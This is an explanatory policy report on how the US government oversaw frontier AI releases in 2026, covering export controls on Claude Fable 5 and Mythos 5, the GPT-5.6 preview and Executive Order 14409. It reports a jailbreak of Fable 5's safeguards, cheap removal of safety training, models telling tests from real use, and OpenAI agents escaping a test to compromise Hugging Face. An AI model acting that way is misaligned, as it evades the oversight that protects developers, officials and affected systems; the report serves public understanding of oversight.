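# What governments can ask of frontier AI developers: early sight, review, trusted access and export limits

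## What governments can ask of frontier AI developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write, program, analyse and carry out long tasks in many fields. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train these models and decide when to offer them and to whom. Governments want a say in those decisions, so they ask developers to show them new models early, let officials test the models before release, give trusted defenders access first, deny access to some foreign users, and report and contain anything that goes wrong. In the United States, these demands rest mostly on agreements, informal requests and older trade law, because Congress has not passed a law settling who may stop a frontier model.

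### The interests at stake

Cyberattacks are the main concern of American policy on frontier AI in 2026. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations, according to company analyses summarised in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Biological weapons are a second concern. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards (filters, refusals and monitoring to block dangerous help) because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons.

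Loss of control means an AI system acts outside anyone's direction and people cannot readily stop it. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a malfunction, separate from misuse. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities until after release.

Governments competing with other states care about who holds the technology. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary government review of new models, and one of its aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). A rival can copy a model's abilities without a break-in by training another model on enough of its answers, which is called distillation. But rivalry can also be a reason to spread models abroad. The administration's strategy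 of July 2025 favours American models that anyone can download, on the ground that they could become global standards (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

Fifteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, seven in July and eight in September. These included testing their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and sharing information on risks with governments. An executive order that year required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it when he took office in January 2025.

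### How a model reaches its users

Training produces a model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most of what a developer can take back, and so most of what a government can ask it to take back, depends on who has a copy of the weights.

| Route | What the user has | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; only the developer's staff run the model | The whole model, before any customer sees it |
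| Limited preview | An account, for a short list of chosen customers | Any customer's access, or the preview itself |
| Access through the developer's servers | An account in an app, or an interface (API) through which other software sends requests | Any account, any function or the whole model |
| Downloadable weights | A complete copy | Only the service that the developer itself still runs |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps a good deal of control after release. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), it can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, cut off a user, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. This control matters because people find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. A jailbreak can be universal, working across many dangerous tasks, or narrow,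 working in only a few. When someone finds either kind in a hosted model, the developer can install a fix for every user at once.

The same control puts customers at risk. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of what export controls mean for countries that rely on foreign AI, points out that an administrative order can remove a hosted model at any time, without notice and usually without a remedy under the customer's contract.

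Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has no control over a copy once it has been downloaded. Websites that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse. A determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or re-uploaded. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

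Having a model's weights does not always mean being able to run it. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run its Kimi K3 model, far more than a private person owns. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) records that Moonshot made the model available on its own servers in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. During those eleven days, the company could still have decided to withhold the weights, but it could not take them back once they were published.

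Developers can combine these routes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how Anthropic offered one underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Both stayed on servers that Anthropic could switch off. Closed weights can still be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

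### Five demands, from information to veto

Early sight gives a government the least control. Officials learn what a model can do before customers get it, and the company still decides what happens next. OpenAI showed the US government GPT-5.6's capabilities and launch plans before announcing the model, according to the company's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. Executive Order 14409 makes early sight more regular by letting a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by a classified test.

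Incident response covers telling the authorities promptly when a model causes serious harm or nearly does, and containing the incident. An incident in July 2026 shows why a government would want to know quickly. During an internal test, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped onto the open internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, Perez reports. The incident didn't depend on customers using the model, so a duty that began only at release would have missed it. A duty only to report leaves the company in charge of the response. The state gains far more power if officials may also order a shutdown.

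Pre-release review lets government staff test a model before the developer offers it to customers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of this testing. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as did the US government. Review gives the government its own findings, but it takes time. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of government access before a developer gives a covered model to its first outside partners.

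Trusted access means giving a capable or less restricted model only to vetted users, such as security teams. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may choose the early recipients of a covered model together with the government, which gives the state influence over who the customers are. A hospital network or software firm that isn't chosen has to wait, however much it needs the model.

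Export limits come closest to a veto. An export control requires a government licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter (the June directive) that barred foreign persons from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless the department granted a licence. The directive formally covered only part of Anthropic's market, but the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

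A general power to stop a release, at home as well as abroad, would go further than any of these measures. Few states have written one down. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. The third section of Executive Order 14409, which creates the review framework, does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

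### What stands behind a demand

The force of a government's demand depends on the consequences of refusing it. Statute is the strongest basis for a demand, because a legislature has publicly set out the duty and a court can enforce it. One such statute, the European Union's AI Act, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold that Toh and Jain describe as a rough proxy for capability. In the United States, state laws on AI require reports, assessments and disclosures, but Perez finds that they give officials no power to interrupt a running system.

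A licence requirement shifts the burden to the developer, because the activity is unlawful until an official permits it. The requirement needs a basis in statute, but the statute may be old and may not mention AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which tells it that it immediately needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China and does not publish them. The department can therefore act within a day, without the notice and comment that a general rule would normally involve.

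A government that buys a lot of software can set terms for its suppliers through contracts. The *AI Action Plan* recommends that federal agencies contract only with developers whose language models are free of "top-down ideological bias". A government can also label a supplier unsafe to buy from. Just Security notes that the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026. Neither step makes it illegal to release a model, but the lost business can be serious for a company with large government customers, or with private customers who work for the government.

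CAISI's testing depends on signed agreements that set out what each developer has consented to. By May 2026, it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. How binding such agreements are depends on their wording. In September 2026, President Trump and several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits that was nonetheless described as "morally binding", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

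An informal request has nothing behind it on paper. An official calls, explains a concern and asks the company to wait.

### Why a voluntary request can bind

In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and initially gave the model to about 20 companies. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

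No law required OpenAI to do this, and the company presented the step as its own choice. OpenAI wrote that it had agreed because this looked like the strongest path to wide release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Agreeing was a commercial calculation about the consequences of refusing. Less than two weeks earlier, the June directive had shown that the government could take a rival's models off the market in an evening. OpenAI described no threat, and none is needed to explain its decision, because it would bring its next model to the same officials in a few months and had reason enough to keep them content.

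Rewards can have a similar effect. The law firm Steptoe told clients that developers who join the voluntary review might face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government sooner. If they do get these benefits, a developer that stays out falls behind competitors that take part, and joining becomes less voluntary as more companies join. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether officials might use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions. The executive order rules out a compulsory licence, but it does not limit what officials may ask for while they hold the model.

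An informal request is also hard to contest because it gives the company no order to challenge in court, where the government may have to name its legal authority. Customers whose access is delayed have even less basis for a challenge. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) object to this informality. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab describes "a backdoor licensing regime" that officials have assembled from existing powers. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI but now opposes its recent decisions, calls the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

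## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on voluntary review. Three days later the June directive led the company to switch both off, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request. Officials and Anthropic agree on most of the dates but disagree about what caused the directive, and much of the evidence on both sides comes from unnamed sources.

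### Before the directive

Officials and Anthropic already disagreed about who should have access to Mythos. Since April, Anthropic had offered an earlier version only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme for repairing software flaws. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company gave the government a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. Some press accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which denied any such link.

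The White House says it first threatened export controls over this customer, about two weeks before the directive. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company cut the customer off without needing a threat (*They screwed us*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, officials were considering the measure before anyone had told them of a jailbreak.

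The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received approval to deploy it (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Administration officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the new executive order. But the agencies had not yet built the order's review process, which was due in August, so on 9 June there was no set procedure for giving or refusing approval.

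### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 for weaknesses found a way to prompt it that bypassed some of its safeguards and led it to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, promptly reported the problem to Anthropic.

The report reached the government on Thursday 11 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to speak to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy spoke to him that day and also raised concerns about the cyber capabilities of other companies' frontier models. At least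 five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a call at 1 pm Eastern time to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. During one of them,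 according to Politico, Bessent told Amodei that this was a bad decision.

The directive arrived at 5:21 pm, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before it could send either model "to any destination worldwide" or give any foreign person access, according to the text quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. He cited a general risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, Reuters reported. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

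The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals. It could not keep serving Americans without risking a violation of the order, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 pm. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### Two accounts of the cause

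David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X the next day. According to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the full cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the control when Amodei refused. He denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Other officials were harsher. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one spoke of the company's "recklessness".

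Anthropic said in its statement of 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said thousands of hours of government and private testing before the launch had found no universal jailbreak. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model.

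*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published later, gave more evidence on how serious the bypass was. It reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the results, but it named the models and made a claim that others can check. Katie Moussouris, head of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to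 lift the restrictions.

Sacks replied that a bypass allowing someone to operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Much of the dispute is about what to measure. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained with it, which was little. Officials were thinking of the powerful model behind the filters and what a better bypass might release. Anthropic's tests show what this technique exposed, but they cannot rule out that another technique would expose more.

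It is harder to establish whether Anthropic "refused". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. The source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. The company clearly contested the finding and left the model running until the letter came. But it did not announce a fix until 30 June, so if it really had 90 minutes to fix or withdraw the model, withdrawal was probably the only way to comply in time.

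The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the government also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear which group officials meant or how they learned of the suspected access. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. Concern about Mythos's customers would help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which went only to vetted partners and already had fewer safeguards. A simpler explanation is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model.

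Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked when the government had first raised its concern, whether it had offered the company a chance to fix the problem, and whether other public models had the same capability. The full list is in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, gave some answers in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he told a House committee the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

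When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That wording is Anthropic's paraphrase of CAISI, and Anthropic does not say when the tests took place. According to S&P Global, Kessler also told the committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the rules did not require one.

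### The return of the models

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend of 13 June and met Commerce officials on Monday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Thursday the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a shared way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

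Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the talks had brought "significant progress" and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The letter removed the licence requirement for institutions listed in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the list held more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The list solved the practical problem that had forced the shutdown, because Anthropic found it far easier to check whether a customer was listed than to check every user's nationality. Fable 5 remained restricted, and Lutnick kept the right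 to change the list at any time.

On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, about 18 days after it became unavailable. The wider group of Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to expand their access, although the law no longer required a licence.

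Lutnick attached conditions to the withdrawal. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, he wrote in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform the government of malicious activity. These commitments were voluntary in form, but the department could reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep them or if circumstances changed.

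### What Anthropic changed and promised

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained it to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report and found that it stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

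Anthropic made four promises about its future conduct:

- Government partners will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand during testing.
- The company will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for independent testing.
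- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work that was nearly two years old, but the proposed scale for rating jailbreaks was newer. Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and suggested four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are correct, weaker models could do the same work as Amazon's technique produced, so the technique would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue about on 12 June, but it would also make Anthropic's main argument from that day part of the standard.

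Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that neither side had identified which of these steps persuaded the government. Officials did not get a jailbreak-proof model, and Anthropic repeated when access resumed that building one was probably impossible.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

In mid-June an administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the next such model, and the company had been discussing it with officials since before the June directive. On 24 June Altman spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Axios reported that the White House's science and technology office and the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI to limit the launch because, according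 to its source, the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own results partly supported that description. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with the earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "Critical" cyber threshold in its safety framework. No customer had yet used the model, and nobody had reported a jailbreak of it.

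The preview began with around 20 organisations on 26 June, the same day as Lutnick's letter on Mythos 5. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI did not disclose their names or types. It expected the list to grow the following week. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names with the government and received feedback, but in his memo to staff, Altman described the government's role as approving each customer.

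OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company complained publicly that such limits keep good tools from defenders, and Altman told employees it had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. CAISI carried out more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, about when Altman had hoped.

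| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Informal request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Scope | All foreign persons on paper; all users in practice | Everyone except about 20 approved organisations |
| Duration | About 18 days for Fable 5; two weeks for Mythos 5 at listed US institutions | 13 days |
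| Stated reason | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; officials also cited a jailbreak | Cyber capability similar to that of Mythos |
| Exit | Letters of 26 and 30 June, after new safeguards and promises | General release after CAISI tests and meetings |

The White House disputes that OpenAI needed anyone's consent to end the preview. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* that the administration had given a "green light", and an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". That matches the text of Executive Order 14409. Other officials have described their role differently. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". S&P Global reported that Kessler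 told the House committee in July that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that stay outside the order's voluntary process.

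## The case for voluntary review led by security agencies

The Trump administration wants security agencies to examine frontier models before release, with each developer's consent, and says that the developer decides when to release. The case for this approach starts with what the agencies know. A developer usually doesn't know which software flaws foreign intelligence services are exploiting, which American networks they have entered or which attacks they have tried without success. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, knows some of this, but it cannot publish what it knows without alerting the people it watches. Evaluators with that knowledge can check whether a model would give a hostile service something it lacks. Executive Order 14409 gives no reason for its choice of agencies, but the NSA's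 secret knowledge would explain why the test is classified and why the agency's director applies it.

Governments can also set up voluntary review faster than they can pass a law. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. Three more companies had signed testing agreements by early May, the president signed the order on 2 June, and officials had a review framework to show companies by early August. Congress would have needed hearings and votes in both chambers to pass a law, and any technical threshold in it might have been out of date by then. Officials and companies can revise an agreement in far less time.

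Companies may also be more open when review is voluntary. If officials cannot veto a release, a developer has less to lose by handing over a model without its safeguards and discussing its worst results. Under compulsory licensing, those results would count against its application. Leaving the release decision with the company also limits the harm from official mistakes, because an agency that overestimates a danger cannot keep a useful model from everyone. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cites a New York Times report that some officials wanted this arrangement from the start, with the government seeing new models first but unable to block them.

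In the spring of 2026, the alternative to voluntary review may have been no review at all. According to Lawfare, Trump dropped an earlier order on the subject amid fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. One source explained the decision by saying that the president "just hates regulation".

The argument from secret knowledge is strongest for cyberattacks and weapons. It is weaker for loss of control, because knowing what foreign spies are doing does little to explain why a model breaks out of a test environment. Developers also see attempted misuse on their own servers that no agency sees.

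### The CAISI agreements

CAISI's agreements are the oldest part of the system. Anthropic and OpenAI have had theirs since August 2024, and CAISI has renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

The agreements bring security officials into the work of CAISI, which is not a security agency. Evaluators from across government can take part in tests, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where evaluators can use material they could not show to a company's ordinary staff. CAISI can test a model again after release.

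Developers often supply model versions with reduced safeguards, which show evaluators what a user could do after getting past the filters or what a thief could do with stolen weights.

The company decides what to do after a test. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes the results as "driving voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no deadline for a fix and no penalty for ignoring a finding.

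### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The White House presents the order mainly as a cybersecurity measure. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with the defence of government networks. Only one of the order's five sections, the third, covers model review (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026).

That section gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA) 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold for which models the government reviews. The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the head of CISA and others. The Commerce Department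 is only consulted, although CAISI, which is part of that department, has the most experience testing these models. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning how the government decided this.

Only cyber capability counts towards the threshold. A model that gave substantial help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order's definition.

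A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order counts back from when the first outside partners get the model and sets no interval between that and general release, so a company could follow the order and still release the model to the public months later. Some accounts, including Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead describe the period as 30 days before public release. Access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.

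The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. A separate section directs CISA to make it easier for federal agencies, states and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, to obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

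The third section ends with the clause that makes the scheme voluntary. Under it, nothing in "this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only prevents officials from reading a licensing power into the review process. The order's general provisions preserve any authority that a department already has by law. The Commerce Department's export powers come from a statute, so the June directive did not breach the order signed ten days earlier. Under another general provision, the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

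### The August framework

The order left the details to a framework, which the administration presented to companies at the White House on 4 August. More than ten companies met with the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House chose not to publish the framework, so what outsiders know about its contents comes from reporters' anonymous sources. The main account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

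| Matter | Text of the order | The framework, according to unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
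| Version reviewed | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Secure handling | Protection against leaks, intrusion and insiders | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides which models are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | Chosen by the developer and the government together | No clear list; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |

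If these accounts are right, the framework is less clear than the order about which models it covers. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's cyber threshold leaves out, but a developer would find it harder to predict whether its model qualifies.

The limit on employees' access is the most ambiguous item, because the sources' published wording could refer to the developer's employees or the government's. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean the developer's employees, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review. That would be a significant demand, because companies use unreleased models in their own work, and an unreleased model was involved in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. But the order requires protection against insider risk while the government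 has access, so the sources may have meant government employees.

When governments ask for nearly finished models, officials test roughly what customers will get, but they see the model late. By then, the company's staff may already have been using it for months, and the developer has little time to deal with a serious problem before the planned launch.

Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Developers cannot withdraw these models after publication, so checking them beforehand is more valuable. The administration has other reasons to exempt them, including its wish to see American open models adopted abroad. The exemption may not last, as Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. However, reviewing American models would not bring in Chinese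 developers. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the scheme relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that "China doesn't care about that."

Reports also differed on whether the framework was finished. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) called it recently completed, while Forlini wrote that companies had come to review a draft. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* later described it as finalised in August but still unpublished around 10 September. The day before, a coalition had asked the president to release it, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

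Apart from any unfairness, secrecy makes a voluntary scheme less effective. People in the industry told Semafor that firms left out of the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the process.

### The September accord and its task force

Review before release does not cover what a model does while its developer is still training and testing it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents during 2026 in which models under test reached outside systems. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that the companies accepted:

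1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
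4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Public companies already check their accounts in much this way. But financial auditors follow detailed common standards, while the AI companies have yet to agree on theirs and have promised to meet regularly to do so. The two-page accord says lawmakers may eventually enact its measures, but it creates no regulatory requirement, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

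A task force called the Super Intelligence Force now oversees the accord. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account that the group had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Two of its four leaders hold security posts. The chairman, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence, and Emil Michael, a vice chair, is an undersecretary at the Department of War. The other vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and Scott Kupor, head of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency.

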